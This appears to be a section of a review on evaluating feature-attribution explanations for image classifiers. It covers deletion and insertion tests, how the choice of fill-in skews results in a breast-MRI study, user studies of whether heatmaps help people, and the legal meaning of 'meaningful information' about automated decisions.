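The most common alternative keeps the network intact and damages the image. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest-ranked downwards, replaces them with something blank, and records the score of the predicted class as it goes. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two results as averages over all $N$ steps:

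$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big).$$

Here $x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels, and $x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}$ is a blank image with only those pixels restored. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Both results depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that gives two pixels 0.99 and 0.01 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The tests therefore cannot check claims about how much each pixel matters, such as how Shapley values divide credit.

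The same map can also get the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. Suppose the photograph with two zebras has ten patches, each zebra fills one of them, and the classifier gives "savannah" a score of 1 if at least one zebra is visible and 0 otherwise. A map that ranks both zebras first has the best possible scores, 0.1 for deletion and 1 for insertion. A map that ranks one zebra first and the other last, below the grass, also has an insertion score of 1, so someone who ran only the insertion test would rate the two maps equally. But the second map's deletion score is 0.9, the worst possible, because the output stays at 1 until the last patch is removed.

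These tests do not always agree with the randomisation test either. Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on three networks, replacing the deleted regions with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both in the randomisation test. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) showed the same pattern. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. The blurring may also have contributed to their result, because it removes fine detail such as edges and leaves most of the rest. A map of edges could therefore do well in this test whether or not it depends on the weights.

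RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those under which the model's score stays high. In *qZACH-ViT*, it did well in pixel-removal tests, but its maps kept a cosine similarity near 1 after randomisation, and only other measures showed their rankings deteriorating. The paper therefore advises caution about RISE's good results.

Another difficulty is that anyone can now train a method to do well on the tests. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to draw attribution maps for a fixed classifier, using a smooth approximation of the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective. A high score is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, although the approach is consistent if one defines importance as whatever these tests measure. Schinagl and colleagues try to address part of this problem by ranking whole regions of varying size during training, partly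 to keep the second network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts.

How faithful an explanation is depends on the classifier as well as the explanation method. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained networks of similar design on two image collections. They trained some with the usual classification objective and others with contrastive objectives, which pull images of the same class together in the network's internal representation and push images of different classes apart. Grad-CAM's maps tended to be more faithful for the contrastive networks.

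Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use a removal test to compare two bird classifiers. They pretrained one on captions and the other on labels, then covered image patches with the median colour of the training images. The caption-trained network's confidence fell faster when they covered the highest-ranked patches. They read this as a difference in what the networks had learned. Part of the difference could also come from how the networks react to patches of flat colour, because a deletion curve cannot separate that reaction from the effect of hiding the bird.

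### Four ways of removing a patch from a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill-in matters. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the representation of the others. It processes each three-dimensional scan as a sequence of slices.

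Poolpol and colleagues compared seven explanation methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout display the attention weights and give the same map for every class. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use the gradient of a class score, so they can give a separate map for each class.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5 per cent. They made the patches black, made them white, filled them with the lowest intensity in the scan, or used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the attention computation and so needs no replacement for it. They tested all four ways of removing patches on the five class-specific methods. The table gives deletion scores for four of these methods and for a random order of removal. Lower scores are better.

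| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and the random order 0.355, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. With attention masking, the best method scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The maps and the classifier were the same in both tests. The black-patch results alone would suggest that the maps contain almost no information about the classifier, but the attention-masking test suggests that the best of them contain a good deal.

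Nearly all of the difference comes from the random order. Removing the patches that the best methods ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence about equally fast whether the patches turned black or dropped out of the computation. Removing patches at random did far more harm when they turned black. The black patches themselves must have disrupted the classifier, wherever they were. Poolpol and colleagues had set black to ten standard deviations below the mean intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. This disruption can hide the effect of losing the evidence, which the test is supposed to measure.

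Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods look similar to a random order whenever the fill-in is a fixed intensity. Their figures support this for black but not for white. White was just as far outside the normal range, yet Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.077, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The amount an unnatural fill-in distorts the test seems to depend on the classifier, and the only way to find out is to include a random order under every fill-in.

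They also report that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the protocol, but the deletion scores vary less than that. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM lead under all four fill-ins, never more than 0.01 apart, and HiResCAM is always last. The lower ranks are uncertain because the paper gives GMAR 0.412 with attention masking in this comparison and 0.445 in its main results. The choice between deletion and insertion matters more than the choice of fill-in. In the insertion test with attention masking, HiResCAM comes third with 0.583. Grad-SAM clearly beat the random order in the deletion test, but here it reaches only 0.525, and its confidence interval overlaps that of the random order, which scores 0.505.

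The largest change came from making the gradient-based methods class-independent. The two attention-only methods have no information about which class the user is asking about, so Poolpol and colleagues made a version of each gradient-based method that averages its maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336, the joint best, to 0.475, the worst of all the class-independent maps and not clearly better than random. Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from information about the class, although averaging may also have harmed Grad-CAM, which wasn't designed for it.

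The classifier was weak, labelling 57 per cent of the test scans correctly and detecting 53 per cent of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues are right in principle that faithfulness concerns the model as it is, good or bad, but low accuracy can still affect the measurement. They mention that results may depend on whether the experimenter tracks confidence in the predicted class or in the true one, and for this classifier the two differ in 43 per cent of the test scans. They also leave open whether the same methods would score best with a stronger classifier. Attention masking works only for transformers, and even with masking, a network that learned from whole scans may behave oddly when most of a scan is missing.

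### Retraining after removal

Black patches may distort the test because the network was not trained on images that contain them. One remedy is to train a network on such images, as Hooker and colleagues did in 2019 with ROAR (remove and retrain). The experimenter removes from every image the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall means that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace. As Poolpol and colleagues recount, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

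This result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because they explain the original network and not the retrained one. Suppose the original classifier uses only the zebra's pixels to recognise a zebra, but the zebras in the training set always stand on dry grass. A faithful map marks the zebra. Once those pixels are removed, the new network can learn to recognise the grass and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map looks no better than a useless one. If the removed pixels match the animal exactly, the new network may also learn to recognise a zebra by its blank outline, which again keeps accuracy high although the map was correct.

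ROAR is therefore better suited to measuring which pixels carry information about the label that other pixels do not. Its successor, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with values closer to those of real images. Poolpol and colleagues cite ROAD as a response to evidence that fixed fill-in values can confound such evaluations. They use attention masking, which requires no fill-in.

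### Images with a known answer

Experimenters can avoid removal by building images for which they know the correct explanation. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images as a sum of three patterns:

$$x = \lambda_1 a\,y + \lambda_2 d\,\rho + \lambda_3 \eta .$$

The label $y$ is either $-1$ or $1$, and the pattern $a$ contains the pixels that vary with it. The random number $\rho$ is unrelated to the label, and the pattern $d$ determines which pixels it affects. The last term, $\eta$, is noise. The weights $\lambda$ set how strong each pattern is. Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these images and counted a pixel as correct if it was statistically associated with the label. They tested LIME, SHAP, LRP and other methods. Most could not distinguish the correct pixels from *suppressor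 variables*, which are features that are unrelated to the label but help the classifier by cancelling noise in other features.

However, Wilming and colleagues check the maps against what is related to the label in the data, and the best classifier for these data uses the suppressors. Its output changes when they change, so a faithful map has to mark them, and the benchmark counts those marks as errors. Even the linear classifier's weights, which describe it completely, would be counted as wrong for the same reason. The benchmark shows that people cannot safely read these maps as a list of what is related to the label, but it does not show that the maps are unfaithful.

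Experiments that plant a shortcut come closer to establishing what the model uses. The experimenter adds a small mark, such as a watermark, to the training images of one class and trains a network. Because the network can learn from marked images without using the mark, the experimenter must then add the mark to other images and remove it from marked ones. If the predicted label changes each time, the network relies on the mark, and a faithful map should score it highly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a similar idea in its two-object images, where the experimenter decides which object determines the label.

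Success with a planted mark may still make a method look better than it is. Pixel scores are best at showing evidence that is small and stays in one place, as a watermark does. The sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example is also a shortcut, and an experimenter could plant it just as easily, but no selection of patches could show it.

### When methods disagree

The weak agreement that Krishna and colleagues measured between methods is easy to see in single images. In *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods picked out a narrow region near the bottom of a medical image, while a version of Grad-CAM spread its scores more widely across it.

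The faithfulness tests do not reliably settle these disputes. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Two methods can also score equally well and produce different maps. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout have the same deletion score, but their maps of scans without a lesion look noticeably different.

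Both of those maps could be acceptable. In the photograph with two zebras, a map that ranks the left zebra first and a map that ranks the right one first have identical deletion curves, as long as the other zebra comes second. A rank correlation counts this as disagreement, although the two zebras are interchangeable for the classifier. Low agreement between maps therefore does not prove that one of them is false. But when agreement is low, a user who sees only one map should not treat the exact order of its regions as a fact about the model.

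### What a pass establishes

No method in these experiments does well under every condition.

| Method | Randomised weights | Removal of ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass (Adebayo and colleagues) | Weaker than guided backpropagation and LRP (Binder and colleagues) |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail on photographs (Adebayo and colleagues), pass on two-object images (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) | Better than plain gradients (Binder and colleagues) |
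| Integrated Gradients | Pass if the comparison keeps the signs, doubtful otherwise (Adebayo and colleagues) | Weaker than guided backpropagation and LRP (Binder and colleagues) |
| LRP | Poor (Binder and colleagues) | Better than plain gradients (Binder and colleagues) |
| Grad-CAM | Pass (Adebayo and colleagues) | Joint best for a given class, worst when averaged over classes (Poolpol and colleagues) |
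| RISE | Depends on the measure of similarity (*qZACH-ViT*) | Good (*qZACH-ViT*) |

Grad-CAM has the best record, but it rests on different networks, images and fill-ins, and the MRI result shows how quickly it can change.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, which is also true of many maps that misrepresent the network. A clear failure is more informative, because a map that stays the same by every reasonable measure after all the weights are randomised cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights.

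Passing a removal test establishes more. It shows that removing the highest-ranked parts changes the output more than removing random ones. This is direct evidence about the network's behaviour, but only for one network and one way of removing parts. It does not confirm the sizes of the scores or show whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on questions of this kind.

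The published scores are also averages over many images (116 in the MRI study), and a method that does well on average can fail on a particular scan. The deletion test does not require a known answer, so a radiology department could run it on that scan. The department would compare the map's deletion curve with the curves for a few dozen random deletion orders and discard the map if its curve was no better.

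## When an explanation is meaningful to its user

A deletion test can be run on a heatmap without anyone looking at it, so a map could pass the test easily and still be useless to radiologists. Meaningfulness has to be tested separately, with people. Researchers have given people quite different tasks, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Understanding, conviction, prediction and decision

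Suppose a classifier labels a breast scan "malignant" and a heatmap highlights one part of it. A radiologist *understands* the explanation if she knows what it claims, for example that the highlighted area affected the score and is not an outline of a tumour. She finds it *convincing* if it makes her more willing to accept the label. She can *predict* the model if the explanation lets her tell what the classifier would return for a similar scan. She *decides* better with the explanation if she makes fewer wrong diagnoses than without it.

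An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. If the heatmap highlights a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, the radiologist understands it at once and can predict that the classifier will do badly on scans from elsewhere. The heatmap gives her no reason to accept the label, and she is better off knowing that. With the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, users decide better but learn nothing about how the model works. A convincing explanation is roughly a plausible one, so a high rating for being convincing is little evidence that an explanation achieves the other three.

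Some experiments measure two of these at once. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a review for the US standards agency NIST, describes one in which participants said what price a model would predict for a house and what price they expected. Someone who knows that the model always overprices flats near a station can get both answers right, even though the two prices differ.

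### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly trusted themselves to recognise interpretability when they saw it. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. Radiologists might read real scans with and without heatmaps while the experimenter counts the missed tumours. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, because a heatmap that is better than no explanation may still be worse than a sentence from a colleague.

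In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. This costs less and allows more participants. In a binary forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to return a different one. Two sound studies at this level can rank the same methods differently, because forced choice measures whether people find an explanation convincing and the simulation tasks measure whether they can predict the model's behavior.

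*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal stand-in for meaningfulness, such as the number of features in an explanation, instead of experiments with people. The complexity term $C(g)$ in LIME and the penalty $\lambda$ on kept pixels in the rate-distortion explanation are such stand-ins, since both rest on the assumption that people find smaller explanations easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

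Machine-learning researchers seldom run user studies. Of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 11 per cent included one, far fewer than claimed to test faithfulness. They did not survey human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Only four of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered their questionnaire had run a user study in the project they described, while 15 reported difficulty explaining the results to end users.

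### "Meaningful" in official texts

"Meaningful" is one of the four principles in the NIST report. An explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), and the people meant to use those reasons should be able to understand them (*meaningful*). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output (*explanation accuracy*), and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for (*knowledge limits*). The third principle rules out explanations that are intelligible but false, which Phillips and colleagues state the first two alone would allow.

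In the same text, meaningfulness depends on the audience. A neuroscientist explains a finding to a colleague in full technical detail and gives an undergraduate only the main points. A developer debugging a system and a regulator checking it against a rule need different information, and one person's needs change with experience. The weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" works for almost everyone, though it leaves out the reason for the warning. A method's score for meaningfulness therefore depends on the user, just as its score for faithfulness depends on the inputs.

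European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

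The Court began by comparing translations of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for important information. The German and English words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary and derived the standard from the information's purpose, which is to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it.

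So a firm cannot satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles counterfactual simulation, except that the firm supplies the answer. According to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably provide this kind of information.

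Under the ruling, unlike in the NIST report, a false explanation does not count as meaningful information, however clear it is, because the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The Viennese court that referred the case had found strong signs that the firm's information was wrong, because the score the firm disclosed to the woman indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite. NIST's separate principles for meaningfulness and accuracy describe that failure more exactly, since a lay reader could understand the disclosed score, but it did not match the decision.

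She could not have discovered the mismatch from a clear explanation alone. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that checking the information would require the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over about a year. If a firm objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So one party can read a simple explanation while another, with more access, checks whether it is true.

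### From pixels to regions and concepts

A single pixel's position and colour don't help explain why a model labelled a photograph "zebra", because the same dark pixel could belong to a stripe or a shadow. Maps that score pixels one by one are also hard to read. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen planned to test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP on users, but dropped all three after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

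Regions are easier to read than individual pixels, but somewhat less faithful. If the classifier responds to the zebra's ear and LIME's super-pixel also contains sky, LIME gives the sky the same weight as the ear. Grad-CAM often computes its map on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so the bright areas can spread well beyond the part of the image the classifier used.

Even a perfectly placed region gives only a location. A bright patch on the zebra's flank could come from a network that responds to stripes, one that responds to the animal's outline or one that responds to any strong contrast. These networks would classify a sofa with a zebra-print cover differently, but their maps of the zebra could be identical. The reader has to guess which feature of the region mattered, and will probably guess whatever a person would have noticed.

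Some networks supply part of the missing information by example. ProtoPNet stores small patches of training images as typical of a class, and explains a prediction by pairing regions of the new photograph with the most similar stored patches. But the network calculates that similarity by its own measure. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to rate the similarity of such pairs and found that their judgements differed from the model's. A reader who sees two striped patches side by side may assume the network matched their stripes when it matched their colour.

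Concept-based explanations name the property directly. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim, co-author of the three levels of evaluation, introduced with colleagues in 2018. To ask whether "striped" matters to the label "zebra", a researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and records the activations $a(x)$ at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary stands for "striped". If $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score, the sensitivity of one image to the concept is

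$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v .$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" at that layer would raise the model's zebra score for 90% of zebra images.

A person can understand and use that sentence, whereas most people could not do the same with a thousand pixel scores. But it is a narrower claim than "the network recognises zebras by their stripes". Only the sign of $S(x)$ counts, so a tiny positive effect in every image gives a score of 1. The direction $v$ also depends on the researcher's examples, so if most of the striped things in them stood on sand, $v$ may partly represent sand. The explanation also cannot include a concept that nobody thought to test.

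Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the form of an explanation strongly affects which concepts appear important. They explained the label "bedroom" using concepts marked as present or absent. When the explanation had to match all the classifier's scores, the three most important concepts were "bed", "building" (which counted against the label) and "pillow". When it had to match only the winning label, they were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Across the different forms of explanation for a scene, the lists of the ten most important concepts had a median overlap of one concept.

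The most readable form also tended to select concepts that are large, common and easy for a network to learn. A reader of the list could not tell that this tendency comes partly from the labelled images rather than the classifier. It arises because a mark for "present" carries little information about a concept that almost never occurs.

Explanations often seem to lose faithfulness as they become more understandable, but researchers have to check this in each case. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that this trade-off exists, though their own figures include an exception. For a version of the classifier that only separates indoor from outdoor scenes, explanations fitted to the winning label were closer to the model's outputs when they used the more readable present-or-absent concepts. Their average distance was 7.13, compared with 15.08 for explanations that used continuous concept values.

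### What happened when people used the maps

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people notice a classifier's mistakes. For each photograph, 320 lay participants saw the classifier's label and confidence and judged whether the label was right. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation throughout or none. About half worked with ImageNet photographs of everything from animals to household objects, and the rest with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Some images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail.

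One group received maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. The program did not use the classifier, so its maps could not explain the classifier's decisions. Any method that does explain them should be more useful. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
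| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map (an optimised mask) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images with the predicted label | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, but similar training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM did. No explanation helped on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues write that maps hurt accuracy there, but their statistics support this only for Extremal Perturbation, since the small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant. The classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the images in the pool, so a participant who rejected every label would have been correct about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any group was on dogs.

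The maps look better under realistic conditions. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results without the adversarial images and weighted easy and hard photographs by how often each naturally occurs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and the best group with a heatmap reached 88.8 per cent. But people shown maps that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by a margin in the same range of 6 to 8 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object, which a map can do without being faithful to the classifier. On dog breeds, the fixed rule did better than people with or without a map.

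Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ImageNet was the easier of the two sets of photographs because about half of it consists of man-made things, many of them familiar. The difference fits the fact that a map highlights a region without showing what about that region should decide the label. Someone who knows what a teapot looks like can still check a highlighted spout against the label, but someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart learns nothing from a bright patch on the muzzle.

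The study also tested three automatic measures that give a map a higher score for falling inside a box drawn around the object. These scores correlated poorly with how well people did. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare deletion tests with users' results, so this finding does not count against those tests.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) instead measured how well people could predict a model's outputs. Participants studied examples of the outputs with explanations, then predicted the outputs for new images without explanations. The study had 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios, and the usefulness of individual attribution methods varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues conclude that better attribution maps will not be enough and that people also need other kinds of information. Their design tests whether a person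 has learned anything from the maps that carries over to new cases, which a deletion curve cannot test.

These experiments date from 2021, and the classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues got only 73 per cent of ImageNet photographs right. A stronger classifier would leave people fewer mistakes to catch, so the gains may differ in size. The comparison with maps that ignore the classifier depends less on the classifier's accuracy, and any new study of heatmaps could include that comparison.

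### Trust in wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges stored patches in a decision tree) and BagNet (a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image). The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of birds or household objects. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They did so only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

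The 60 per cent figure shows that the explanations often failed to warn people. Knowing whether they also raised trust would require the rate for the same predictions without explanations. The distinction task gives firmer evidence about usefulness, because a general inclination to believe the model cannot help anyone choose among four of its predictions. The explanations gave some information about which prediction was correct, but too little for a person to rely on.

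*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* on the grounds that people differ greatly when they put numbers on vague qualities such as similarity. It also objects that the study grouped the stored patches by class and hid their activation values, which is not how the models use them. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for heatmaps. They also point to a problem that better questions would not solve, which is that a full explanation may be too complex for anyone to follow, while a simplified one is a different explanation. The ProtoTree model for birds had 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found its full explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues had participants decide only the last two steps.

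People like explanations despite such results. Participants in *HIVE* preferred a model with explanations to one without, and would switch only if the unexplained model was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire, 44 per cent of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them significantly and another 32 per cent moderately. The researchers note that people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply, and cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Arrighi and colleagues warn that unfaithful maps can create a false sense of security by suggesting that a model uses the right features when it uses noise or a chance pattern. Users would like such a misleading map too, so their approval is weak evidence of an explanation's quality.

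### An explanation that people prefer and that is false

Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants by postcode. Most people in the rejected districts also have low incomes, so a rule based only on income gives the same answer as the model on nearly all past applications. If an applicant had to choose between the explanations "your income is too low" and "you live in the wrong district", she would probably choose the first as more reasonable, even though it is false. The lender would certainly rather send that one too. Both explanations are equally short, so simplicity doesn't account for the preference.

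The explanation also does well on other tests, since the user understands it and could use it to predict most of the lender's decisions correctly. A lender could even deliberately arrange for a false explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe attacks in which a developer wraps a biased model so that it behaves differently on the slightly altered inputs LIME relies on, which makes LIME return a harmless-looking explanation.

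Counterfactual simulation would show that the income rule is false, provided that the experimenter runs the model on the changed application rather than only checking the applicant's answer against the explanation. The applicant would predict that a higher income secures the loan, but the model would still refuse it. Without that experiment, she may learn this only after taking a better-paid job and applying again. If she wants to contest the decision, the explanation she preferred leaves her worse off than having none, because she will argue about her income while the model keeps rejecting her application because of her district.

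## What it means to remove part of an input

The loan applicant could find out whether income matters by changing it on the form and running the model again. Leaving the income blank would not work, because a model trained on complete forms needs a number in every field. Image classifiers have much the same limitation. A convolutional network slides small filters across a full grid of numbers, so it cannot process a photograph with missing pixels.

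Most attribution methods nevertheless rely on what the model would return without some part of the input. Each removal depends on a *value function* $v(S)$, a rule that gives the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are known. The model determines this value only when $S$ contains every part, in which case $v(S) = f(x)$. Someone has to choose a rule for all the other sets, and Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice in attribution with Shapley values.

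### Five kinds of fill-in

To remove the zebra from the photograph of dry grass, we leave the kept parts $x_S$ unchanged and replace the rest with the fill-in.

A *fixed colour* is the simplest replacement, usually black, grey or the average colour of the data set. But the replacement is also part of the image, so a black square on grass adds an object with four sharp edges. On a night sky, the same square removes nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

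*Blur* replaces the region with a smoothed version of itself. This avoids the sharp edges but leaves some of the evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed.

*Independent noise* gives every removed pixel a random value that doesn't depend on its neighbours. Kolek and colleagues match the noise's average and spread to the photograph's, but the region still looks like television static.

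*Pieces of another real input* come from a second photograph, chosen at random, at the same position. The piece is realistic in itself but need not fit its surroundings, so part of a kitchen may appear in the savannah. Averaging over many such photographs $X'$ gives the value function behind interventional Shapley values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the removed parts.

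*Draws from the conditional data distribution* do take the surroundings into account. The conditional data distribution is the probabilities of the removed parts given the kept ones, and the corresponding value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

Given the grass and the sky, the gap might contain more grass, a bush, an antelope or another zebra. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for photographs, so practitioners approximate them with generative models. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two formulas give the same result only if the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

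Of the fill-ins they list, Kolek and colleagues accept only the generative one as realistic, and classify constants, noise and blur as off-distribution. That is reasonable for photographs, but whether a fill-in is realistic also depends on the data. In the radio maps that Heiß and colleagues studied, deleting a building or a measurement can leave a valid map of a city, so filling in zeros can be realistic.

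### Why unrealistic inputs are weak evidence

An *off-distribution input* is one that the data distribution would almost never produce. Training adjusts a network to give the right outputs on the training inputs. If those inputs contain no savannahs with a black square in the middle, training doesn't specify what the network should return for one. Its output depends on its architecture, its random starting point and what it learned from other images. Heiß and colleagues argue that such an input may lie where the model has never developed an adequate decision boundary. The score for "savannah" may then drop because the square is unusual, as happened with the black patches on the breast scans.

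The output a model returns for a strange input is still a fact about the model, but it is doubtful whether we can infer from it why the model made its original prediction.

Statisticians have raised the same objection about tabular data. A common way to measure how much a column matters is to shuffle its values among the rows, so that rows receive values from other real inputs, and see how much worse the model predicts. In a table of flats, shuffling the number of rooms but not the floor area can produce a flat of 25 square metres with nine rooms, and the model has to extrapolate to it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that such measures can be very misleading when features depend on one another, and that a sound measure requires fitting at least one more model.

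*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) returns to a test case from that line of work, in which the true importance of every feature is known. When the first two features were uncorrelated, the estimates from shuffling matched the true values for all features and all models. When they were correlated, the estimates for both were wrong. The paper proposes restricting which values may be exchanged, which lowers the estimates. These lower estimates can also mislead. If the floor area nearly determines the number of rooms, a restricted shuffle barely changes the number of rooms, so that feature's estimated importance will be small even if the model relies on it heavily.

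### What black squares do to image classifiers

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of fill-ins using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, comparing a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer. For the convolutional network, they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For the transformer, which represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, they dropped the tokens of the removed patches. Like attention masking, dropping tokens requires no fill-in.

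When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, labelled it "crossword puzzle", which fits the black squares but not the worm. The transformer kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug". Across the data set, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They often changed even when the researchers removed the least conspicuous regions first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. The researchers call this distortion *missingness bias*.

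Filling the removed area with the data set's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and part of that improvement may come from the evidence that blurring leaves behind.

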